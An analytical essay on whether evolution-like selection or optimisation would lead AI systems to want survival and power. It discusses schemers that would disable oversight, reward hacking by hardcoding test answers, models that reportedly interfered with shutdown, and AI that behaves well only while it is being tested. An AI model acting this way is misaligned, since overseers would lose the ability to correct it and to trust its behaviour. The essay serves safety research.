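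These experiments show that the best goal for a limited learner can differ from fitness, but they don't show what selection would produce in general. The researchers chose which rewards to try. Every agent lived for a fixed number of steps, so a desire to survive could not have helped. Singh and colleagues note that in the first experiment an agent rewarded only for fitness could learn the best behaviour given enough time, a suitable learning method and an unchanging environment.

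*Why Ensuring Flourishing Is Not About Alignment* argues more generally that fitness only describes variants and can't be coherently defined as a reward to maximise. Singh and colleagues could use such a reward because they defined fitness as food eaten. A wild animal's fitness depends on rivals it may never meet and on descendants born after its death, so the animal couldn't use fitness as a reward even if biologists agreed on a definition.

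### Which means become ends

Selection can therefore turn a means of reproducing into something an agent wants for its own sake. Survival, resources and knowledge could all become final goals in this way, and Berglas would be partly right. But whether a means becomes a final goal depends on the agent's environment and limits. The worm-eating agent's liking for novelty would waste its time if worms always appeared in the same place. A liking for sweetness is of little use to cats, which hunt and live on meat. They can't taste sugar because one of the genes for their sweet receptor no longer works, as Xia Li and colleagues reported in 2005.

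Samuelson and Swinkels use snakes and mushrooms to show how much depends on what an agent can learn. Suppose each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous on any one occasion, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly survive the first meal and learn from the illness. The swamp gives no such warning, and a person who keeps crossing it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trips. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that doesn't fade when somebody says that a particular snake is harmless.

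An agent can't learn about death from its own experience, so by this argument selection would favor built-in fears of whatever tended to kill the agent's ancestors. But the argument weakens as agents get better at reasoning, so Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need a built-in fear of being unplugged. Selection would therefore favor a built-in desire for survival more strongly in a simple system than in one that already understands why survival is useful.

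The psychologist Donald Campbell called evolved likes and fears of this kind vicarious selectors. They are the inner substitutes for selection that Heylighen describes. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Campbell thought of these selectors as arranged in layers. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain will avoid the bush. Heylighen stresses that animals don't add all these signals into a single score.

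He also describes an organism's instinctive values as an internal representation of the demands of fitness, since natural selection removes organisms whose selectors make systematic mistakes. But selection removes only organisms whose mistakes were common and harmful to fitness while it was acting. A strong liking for sugar was not a systematic mistake until sugar became cheap. So to predict what an animal will do in new surroundings, we need to know its selectors, because the demands of fitness there are a poor guide.

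### When biologists can speak of an organism's goal

Even so, biologists often explain behaviour by treating an organism as an agent that is trying to reproduce. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha examined when this is legitimate. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's evolved traits must work together towards a single overall goal. Most traits of most organisms meet this condition. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons all help it to catch prey, which in turn helps it to breed.

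Conflict between genes can break this unity. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which damages sperm that lack it. As a result, these males often pass it to more than 90 per cent of their offspring, instead of the usual half. Males that inherit two copies are sterile, if they survive. The trait that damages the sperm doesn't serve the same end as the mouse's other traits, so no single goal accounts for all of them.

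When the condition does hold, biologists can say that an organism behaves as if it had a goal, which helps explain its traits. But the organism might not keep pursuing that goal in new conditions. In an ancestral forest, a person who likes sweet things may behave just like someone trying to maximise descendants, and the difference shows only when saccharin is available. Berglas needs more than this as-if goal, because he wants to predict what machines will do in circumstances nobody has seen yet.

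### Three motives that training can't tell apart

Developers face the same difficulty with AI systems. During training, they adjust a system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict what motives this will produce. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the model's central question is which patterns of thinking lead to actions in training that give those same patterns influence after training. The essay gives three main candidates.

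| Candidate | What it wants for its own sake | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence after training, or something that leads to it, such as reward | Scoring well is what it wants, or leads directly to it |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term goal | Scoring well helps it to gain power later, which it can use for that goal |
| Kludge | A mixture of things that went with high scores, such as passing tests or pleasing users | Training tuned the mixture to score well |

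Fitness-seekers can also want different things. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. One system might want a high reward for its current task, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward.

Suppose a model can pass a programming test by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. If training rewards this, all three candidates will do it, so we can't use the test results to tell them apart. They may behave very differently after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* expects a schemer to try to disable oversight or take power from people when it can. A capable reward-seeker might find creative new ways to get reward. A kludge would probably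 keep its habit of cheating, but is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it has never tried before.

Step 4 is correct only for the fitness-seeker. The kludge is like a person who likes sweetness, and the schemer is like Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself as a means to another goal. Even a fitness-seeker doesn't necessarily want to persist. If it wants only a high reward for its current task, it has no reason of its own to object if somebody deletes it afterwards.

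This ambiguity need not disappear as AI systems become more capable. A system that understands its training has less need of proxies, which removes one reason to expect kludges but doesn't determine the system's final goal. Samuelson and Swinkels found that a perfectly informed agent does best if it wants only success, but they compared it with an agent that also likes particular actions. They didn't consider an agent with a distant goal that requires success first. A schemer has such a goal, and it would make the same choices during training as a fitness-seeker that understood the training equally well.

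The model also leaves out some influences on motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that an AI's own reflection might be the main cause of what it wants. Culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes people's motives, and the essay predicts something similar for AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. Their motives could then change after training.

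### How far training resembles evolution

Comparisons between training and evolution are disputed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution works on two levels and AI training doesn't. Evolution changes genes once per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes, assuming two updates a second for 20 years. Nothing in the brain's learning process refers to fitness, so he finds it unsurprising that people don't want fitness. Developers, by contrast, adjust the AI model itself and can choose what to reward.

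Pope also compares a person who grows up today to a new training run on new data, rather than to an AI trained in one environment and then used in another, because people never stop learning. He therefore sees no reason to infer from contraception that AI systems will behave very differently after training.

The idea of a fresh training run fits contraception better than sweetness. People learn about contraception, and the culture they grow up in affects how many children they want. But newborns already prefer sweet tastes, so different experience can't fully explain why people like saccharin. In Pope's terms, the new training run still uses the old reward system, which natural selection shaped.

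Pope's argument about two levels is harder to answer. It gives good reason to think that rewards affect an AI's motives more directly than fitness affected ours. However, the behavioural selection model depends on the fact that different motives can earn the same reward, which is true however directly the reward acts, so the model doesn't need an analogy with human evolution. Pope's own view of training seems closest to the kludge, since he expects that training a model to do something in certain circumstances mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. His objection also counts against Berglas, who can't use evolved animals as evidence about trained systems if evolution and training differ so much.

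Heylighen accepts the comparison that Pope rejects. Following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, he regards learning from reward as a faster form of selection, in which successful responses persist and unsuccessful ones disappear. But he points out that AI systems succeed by satisfying their users, and he expects this to make them submissive and inclined to flatter. So even if training is a form of selection, that alone doesn't imply that AI systems will want to survive.

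What an AI ends up wanting may also depend on what it learned before anyone rewarded it. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour, how training carries over to new situations, and studies of models' internal workings.

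If they are right, rewarding one kind of behaviour may also strengthen other traits of a character who behaves that way. A model could then act as if it feared being switched off because the character it plays has that fear, even though the fear never improved its score. Masumori and Ikegami gave a similar explanation for the attacks in their simulated world. But a character who did the same work equally well without the fear would earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't favour either character.

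## The same goals derived from optimisation theory

If almost any goal led to the same behaviour, we could predict that behaviour without knowing which goal training had given an AI system. Omohundro argued informally that agents that plan will try to survive and gather resources for almost any goal, and other researchers have since tried to prove it. Their proofs assume an agent that chooses the best available way to reach some goal. The proofs don't assume rivals, heredity or a measure of fitness, so they can apply to a single agent.

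### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources, produce more of them or change the region's state. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

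Some actions eventually return the resources they use, as solar panels generate the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of such actions a "cheap lunch". Suppose a cheap lunch in one region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is better than any plan without them. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan takes resources from it. This can also be true if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's best and worst states differ by 5 points, and the extra resources would add 8 points elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes them.

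They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells. Each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose people live in a region that reads 1001 and want to keep that pattern, while the agent values 1s only in another region, which reads 0000. If the agent leaves the people alone, it can burn two of its own 0s to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four cells in the people's region, it can score 4. An agent that valued 1s equally in both regions would keep the people's two 1s, but it would still destroy their pattern by burning or changing both 0s.

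Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude from the model that such an agent would trade with people only while trade brought it more than taking their resources would. They add that plentiful energy in space wouldn't protect the earth, because an agent that could take the earth's resources as well would have a reason to, unless doing so used up more resources than it yielded.

These results depend on convenient assumptions. One is that only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter to the agent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case where delay does matter, in which an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the delivery. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best plan, however hard that is, and that it stands outside the universe it acts on, so it can't break down or die. Benson-Tilsen and Soares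 acknowledge that they could represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance by adding states that take away the agent's actions, so their model is more informative about resources than about survival.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner and four colleagues addressed shutdown more directly in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They left the rewards unspecified and looked for actions that are optimal for most ways of arranging the rewards among the states.

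Suppose an agent can either press a switch that turns it off for good or go through a door to a hall with three rooms. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up. The rewards for being off and for the three rooms are 10, 5, 3 and 0, in some order. Being off gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so going through the door is optimal in three-quarters of them. Any four different rewards would give the same result. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 per cent.

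The general theorem compares the futures that two actions leave open. If, after we relabel some states, every future available after the second action is also available after the first, then the first is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that discount later rewards, and a related result for long-run averages covers the switch and the door. They also defined the power of a state *s* as

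power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. V(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward in *s*. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the hall has a power of 0.75, because that is the average of the best of three rewards. Being off has a power of 0.5 rather than zero, because the agent also gets a reward for being off, which averages 0.5.

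Thorstad points out that power in this sense isn't power over people. An agent could want it in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues did suggest that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they offered this as a conjecture.

Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the agent can stay in any of them, one of them gets the highest reward in 12 out of 15 cases, so most arrangements now favour Dreamland over the three rooms. Thorstad sees two possible responses. We can trust the count, which implies that we can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or we can hold that an intelligent agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states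 is a poor guide to what it will do.

The second response seems right for most useful machines. A robot built to run a factory gets its reward from the factory, so all 12 dream states are equally worthless to it. That restores the prediction that the robot will avoid shutdown, but the prediction now depends on some knowledge of what the robot wants.

### A force that keeps futures open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a physical rule that keeps options open without any reward at all. They called it a causal entropic force:

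force = T × (rate at which S increases with position)

*S* is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over some future period, and *T* sets the strength of the force. The force pushes a system towards positions that leave the most possible futures open.

For example, suppose a counter moves one square left or right at each step in a corridor of five squares. Over two steps it can follow 2 paths from an end square, 3 from the square next to it and 4 from the middle. If the paths are equally likely, S is the logarithm of their number, so the force pushes the counter towards the middle. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the same rule kept a pole balanced upright on a moving cart. It also made one disk use a second disk to knock a third out of a narrow tube, which they compared to an animal using a tool to get food.

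Nothing makes real systems follow this rule. If something did, physics alone would make them keep their options open, without selection or goals. But a real pole falls over, and a gas spreads through its container instead of gathering in the middle. The simulated pole stays up because the programmers added the force. Ordinary entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band, come from the present motion of molecules, while the added force depends on calculations about possible futures.

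Living agents don't follow the rule either. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in 2013 that an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape, and doesn't wait forever to keep both options open. Similarly, an agent that wanted a reward would go into the best room, while one that followed the rule would stay in the hall. Engineers can still design a controller using the rule, but it would keep its options open because they designed it to.

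### Are an agent's desires a random draw?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices this makes likely. He gives each possible world a random value. These values are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is staying on and the other is shutting down.

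With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values of the worlds follow a bell curve, acts A and B each lead to a known world, and act C leads by a coin toss to one of two others. The average of two independent values tends to be less extreme than a single value, so C is less likely than A or B to be the best or the worst act. The agent chooses A and B about 35 per cent of the time each, and C about 30 per cent. This bias has no clear connection with survival, and Gallow notes that keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than ending it.

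However, single decisions are a poor test of instrumental goals, because energy and continued existence are useful for what they let an agent do later. For series of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, since more of the possible plans begin with them. At the switch and the door, for example, three of the four plans begin with the door. In reply to a critic, Gallow adds that such acts may also leave more to chance, so this bias can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance. He doesn't know which is stronger. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, although *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires this.

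The assumption that values are independent is hard to accept. An agent that wants paperclips values a world with 1,000,001 of them about as much as a similar world with 1,000,000. Independent random values would almost never produce this pattern, or any other goal we could describe in a sentence. Gallow replies that anyone who rejects his way of drawing desires should propose a better one.

Thorstad objects to random draws for another reason. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Training doesn't shuffle an AI system's rewards at random either, so the share of arrangements that favour staying on isn't the probability that a trained system will want to stay on. This is a good objection to reading 18 out of 24 as a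 forecast, but it doesn't show that developers get the goals they intend, since different motives can earn the same reward in training.

### Having resources and pursuing them

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis is unclear until we know what it means to promote a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that we always have to name the alternative we are comparing the action with.

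An agent that acquires an extreme amount of resources is more likely to achieve almost any goal than one that acquires none, but agents will rarely have to choose between these extremes. Sharadin suggests that we could make the choice rarer still by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. It would be more worrying if agents had a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, but for many goals they don't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

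On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. Gaining resources then does even less to promote the goal, because an extra dollar doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which the agent has its gum.

The gum buyer is in a hurry, so the delay from repeated checking would outweigh any tiny gain in certainty. This distinguishes the buyer from Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, which might seem to be a counterexample.

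Some goals have no natural end, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that even here, having extreme resources is different from trying to get them, since an ambitious attempt can fail badly. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to bring in 100 computers, while an ambitious one brings in 1,000 if it works and none if it doesn't. If the number of digits is directly proportional to the number of computers, the ambitious plan yields more digits on average whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent. So for open-ended goals, the reply counts against reckless plans but is much less reassuring about an agent capable enough to succeed.

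Thorstad describes a similar gap between what would help a goal and what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
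- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and Thorstad argues that the usual evidence supports only the weaker ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point. They note that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people in other states.

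Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept the bank example. In their model, an agent that cares enough about what it would destroy in a region won't strip it for resources, but will still rearrange it to suit its own goals. People who live there get what they want only if the agent wants much the same, and a theorem that covers all goals can't show whether AI systems will. As evidence, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to an imagined case is weak evidence of how it would act in a real one, and some models that use tools have reportedly interfered with shutdown while trying to finish ordinary tasks.

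### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to prove convergence with fewer assumptions about agents' goals and surroundings. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first option. If the first option extends the range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it.

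Survival seems to fit this description. If an agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, it can apparently bring about whatever would have happened without it, and it can do other things as well. Tarsney calls this an idealisation. For example, the robot that wants to use as little electricity as possible uses some just by staying on, so it has to be off to get the result it wants most.

More importantly, real options usually expand an agent's range in one direction and shrink it in another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, and the second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each ability for two agents.

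| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| To get one excellent outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first agent prefers to rule out an outcome, and the second prefers to make one more likely. Without knowing which kind of agent we have, we can't say which ability gives it more power. Tarsney uses an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of options by power, or by anything else, predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. Step 1 of the derivation has a similar problem, because we can't say which variant is fitter without knowing the environment.

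Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more about agents that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would have much to gain from seeking such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. If many agents of similar strength prevent one another from gaining such power, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

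### No strategy is best in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, limits what any general argument of this kind can achieve. It concerns procedures that search for a good value of an unknown function by checking one input at a time, without repeats. Any two such procedures do equally well on average over all possible functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values.

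We can verify this for two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two values, 0 and 1, which allow four possible functions. The table shows how many checks a procedure needs to find a 1.

| Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Checks if it starts with *a* | Checks if it starts with *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never finds one | Never finds one |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each procedure finds a 1 on its first check for two functions, on its second check for one, and never for the remaining one. Starting with *a* is better for one function and worse for another. The result of the first check doesn't help either, because if a procedure finds a 0 at *a*, the value at *b* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

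An agent's actions change its surroundings, so this theorem about search doesn't apply to agents directly, but the same kind of symmetry does. For every world where the switch turns the agent off and the door leads to three rooms, there is another where the door turns it off and the switch leads to the rooms. Averaged over both worlds, the two actions do equally well. This doesn't contradict Turner's theorem, which rearranges only the rewards and doesn't change where each action leads. We can also describe a world where anything that stores energy soon explodes. So neither gathering resources nor keeping options open is the best strategy over all possible worlds, and no trait is the fittest in all of them.

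The usual reply is that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. Suppose we learn that the value at *a* is never lower than the value at *b*. That rules out the second row of the table. Starting with *a* now finds a 1 at once for two of the three remaining functions, while starting with *b* finds one for only one of them. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that the theorem holds only for sets that contain every rearrangement of each of their functions, so it doesn't hold for these three.

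The physical world has a lot of structure of this kind. Energy is conserved, nearby places tend to have similar temperatures, and the laws of nature don't change from day to day. So some strategies work in many environments. Almost any machine with a long task does better with a reliable power supply. But there are many ways to get energy, and which one works best depends on where the machine is and what it is competing with.

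### What selection adds

Both routes to survival and resource-gathering, from optimisation and from selection, can draw on the same three physical facts.

| Physical fact | Why it matters to a planner | Why it matters under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Resources are finite | What it uses for one purpose it can't use for another | Variants that get less tend to leave fewer copies |
| Things decay | It may wear out before it finishes a long task | Lineages that neither last, repair themselves nor make copies disappear |
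| Some losses are irreversible | If nobody restarts it, it loses all its later choices | An extinct lineage doesn't come back |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely mainly on finite resources and on burned cells staying burned. Turner's result about shutdown relies on irreversible loss. If the agent could go from the off state into the hall, pressing the switch would not close off any rooms, and a planner would have little reason to avoid it. Neither proof depends on decay, because the agents in both models never wear out. None of these facts requires a single quantity that ranks all variants, so the optimisation route does not need step 1 of the derivation.

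Selection can act on agents that don't plan, such as the self-copying programs, but only if some variants can disappear. The prediction from optimisation is strongest for an agent that could become more powerful than all its rivals. The two routes can also lead to opposite predictions. An optimising robot may resist being unplugged, but if owners scrap every robot that resists, selection favours robots that don't.

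Selection can also remove the exceptions that the theorems allow. Suppose there are 24 agents at the switch and the door, one for each arrangement of the rewards. Six of them, a quarter, turn themselves off, and 18 go through the door. Afterwards, the only agents still running are those that chose not to shut down. If they can copy themselves, their goals can spread to new agents. But each of the three rooms was preferred by six of the survivors, so this filter doesn't favour any of their final goals over the others. Selection would favour one of those goals only if agents in one room lasted longer or made more copies than agents in another.

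## Whether selection acts on artificial agents

The agents that went through the door could spread their goals only if they could copy themselves. Most AI systems don't copy themselves; people copy them, pay for the computers they run on and decide which versions to keep. Step 2 of the derivation claims that advanced artificial agents undergo selection by a universal measure of fitness. This is true only if selection acts on them and favours the same thing everywhere, rather than whatever their owners like.

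### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI. His argument has three premises: AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, competition will make selection strong, and selection tends to favour selfish traits. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

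Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers adapt existing models and reuse the data and designs that worked. Hendrycks counts this resemblance as heredity even when a developer trains a model from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because people adopt the ones that are cheap, accurate or pleasant to use. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one of Hendrycks's critics, accepts all of this in his essay *The Selfish Machine*.

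Hendrycks expects companies that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hand over fewer, so that human checks gradually disappear. He imagines a war in which commanders may well accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons, because they are certain to lose the war if they hold them back. He also contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with today's systems, which learn from data in ways that even their developers don't fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems have become better at resisting their developers.

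The premise about selfishness depends on an unusual definition. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one so involved in daily operations that its owner can't do without it. The second is more likely to last, even if it never tried to become indispensable. Similarly, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will often outperform the law-abiding agent.

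An AI that puts people out of work is also selfish by this definition, even if it doesn't know what a person is, and so is the tractor, which spread at the expense of farm labourers. It is hard to deny that selection favours selfishness in this sense, but we can't infer from this what an agent will do when somebody tries to shut it down.

Hendrycks considers whether selection might make AI systems kind to people instead, since animals often help one another. He thinks the usual reasons for helping wouldn't extend to people. Animals return favours only while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a far more capable machine. Selection can also favour helping relatives if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the loss to the helper. But an AI isn't related to people, so *r* is zero, and no benefit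 to them is large enough to meet this condition.

In an appendix, Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. An agent can spread its information by giving resources to its offspring, or by dying to protect similar agents, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder. So even if all his premises are true, it doesn't follow that each AI agent will protect itself or gather as much power as it can.

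### Selection against retraining

Hendrycks supports his use of Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Nothing in it refers to genes. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of copies a variant leaves, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (w × Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies and Δz is how much the copies differ from their original. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The first term is the selection term and the second is the copying term.

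Suppose half of all AI variants have some trait, and people copy each of these 1.2 times on average and each of the others once. We set *z* to 1 for variants with the trait and 0 for the others. The number of copies averages 1.1 and has a covariance of 0.05 with *z*, so the trait's share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Counting gives the same result, since 50 variants with the trait leave 60 copies, 50 without it leave 50, and 60 out of 110 is 54.5 per cent.

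If developers dislike the trait and train it out of 10 per cent of the 60 copies that have it, 54 of the 110 copies still have it, or 49.1 per cent. The selection term is still +4.5 percentage points, but the copying term is −5.5, so the trait becomes rarer even though selection favours it.

If developers do the same in every generation, the trait's share settles at 40 per cent, because a rare trait has a bigger advantage over the population's average than a common one. To eliminate it, they would have to remove it from at least one copy in six. People can therefore still decide the outcome when Lewontin's conditions hold, depending on how strong selection is and how much they retrain.

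Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that machines that copied themselves perfectly would not evolve, however good they were at replicating. In the Price equation, exact copying makes the copying term zero. Selection can still sort the variants that already exist, and in the example without retraining it raises the trait from 50 to 99 per cent in about 25 generations. Little variation is left by then, so the next generation adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Once no variation remains, the covariance is zero and the trait stops changing. Hintze's populations came close to this when a mutation switched off the line of code that added mutations.

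Exact copying is easy for computers. Engineers can attach a 128-bit check code to a file, and a randomly damaged copy then has about 1 chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of passing the check. If machines made a trillion copies a second for a billion years and damaged every one, the chance that any of them passed would still be about 1 in 10 billion. This assumes that the errors are random and the checking works, and it covers only accidental changes. Developers also change AI systems on purpose, and a system that keeps learning changes itself, so there will be plenty of variation unless somebody prevents it.

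### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks at length in the journal version of *The Selfish Machine*. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but consider these a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. They borrow a scale from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* distinguishes full, or paradigmatic, cases of natural selection from marginal ones.

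A population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. For example, most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate, and empires grow at one another's expense without clearly having offspring. The table compares AI development with a full Darwinian population, using features that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

| Feature | Full Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
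| Copying | Accurate, with occasional random errors | Exact for files, with mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a large redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own features | Its features, but also its maker's money and customers |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

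Sharing between rivals can weaken selection, which works best on separate lineages. If one company discovers a better training method and its competitors copy it within months, the method spreads without the company's other practices. Boudry and Friederich note that bacteria also exchange genes, so sharing alone doesn't make AI development unlike biology.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. An engineer who understands why a design failed can skip thousands of variants that blind trial and error would have to test. Even if the variants were random, it would make a great difference whether a person picked among them. Lewontin's conditions don't include this distinction, so Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the broad definition, which includes animal breeding, and then predicts the selfishness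 that we see in wild animals, which no one breeds.

### Breeding for docility

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their temperament in part, and differ in how many puppies they leave. But most dogs are friendly, because breeders have usually refused to breed from those that attack people. In the biological sense, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and will try to weed out any that look deceitful or power-seeking.

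Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Domesticated animals also keep some traits of their wild ancestors. Boudry notes in the shorter essay that farm animals still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors, although language models learn from the writing of humans, who do.

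Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replies that developers who want to stay in business can't choose freely. If competition dictates what they select, he sees no useful difference between their choices and natural selection. This is a fair point about developers' freedom, but it doesn't settle which traits competition rewards. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, the same model became more or less accurate depending on how much mistakes and words cost.

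Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines with poor safety records lose passengers, and Boudry and Friederich report that legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades under strict regulation. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either, because people use it for so many things and even its developers can't fully explain how it works. But they point out that breeders, despite producing some poisonous potatoes, improved crops and livestock for centuries without knowing about DNA.

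The comparison with airlines is also imperfect because everyone can see a crash, whereas an AI's faults may be hidden. Darwin observed that a breeder can select only on "external and visible characters", and the same is true of a developer who judges an AI by its behaviour. Hendrycks compares the danger to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. People would then tend to select systems that look docile, including some that might not be.

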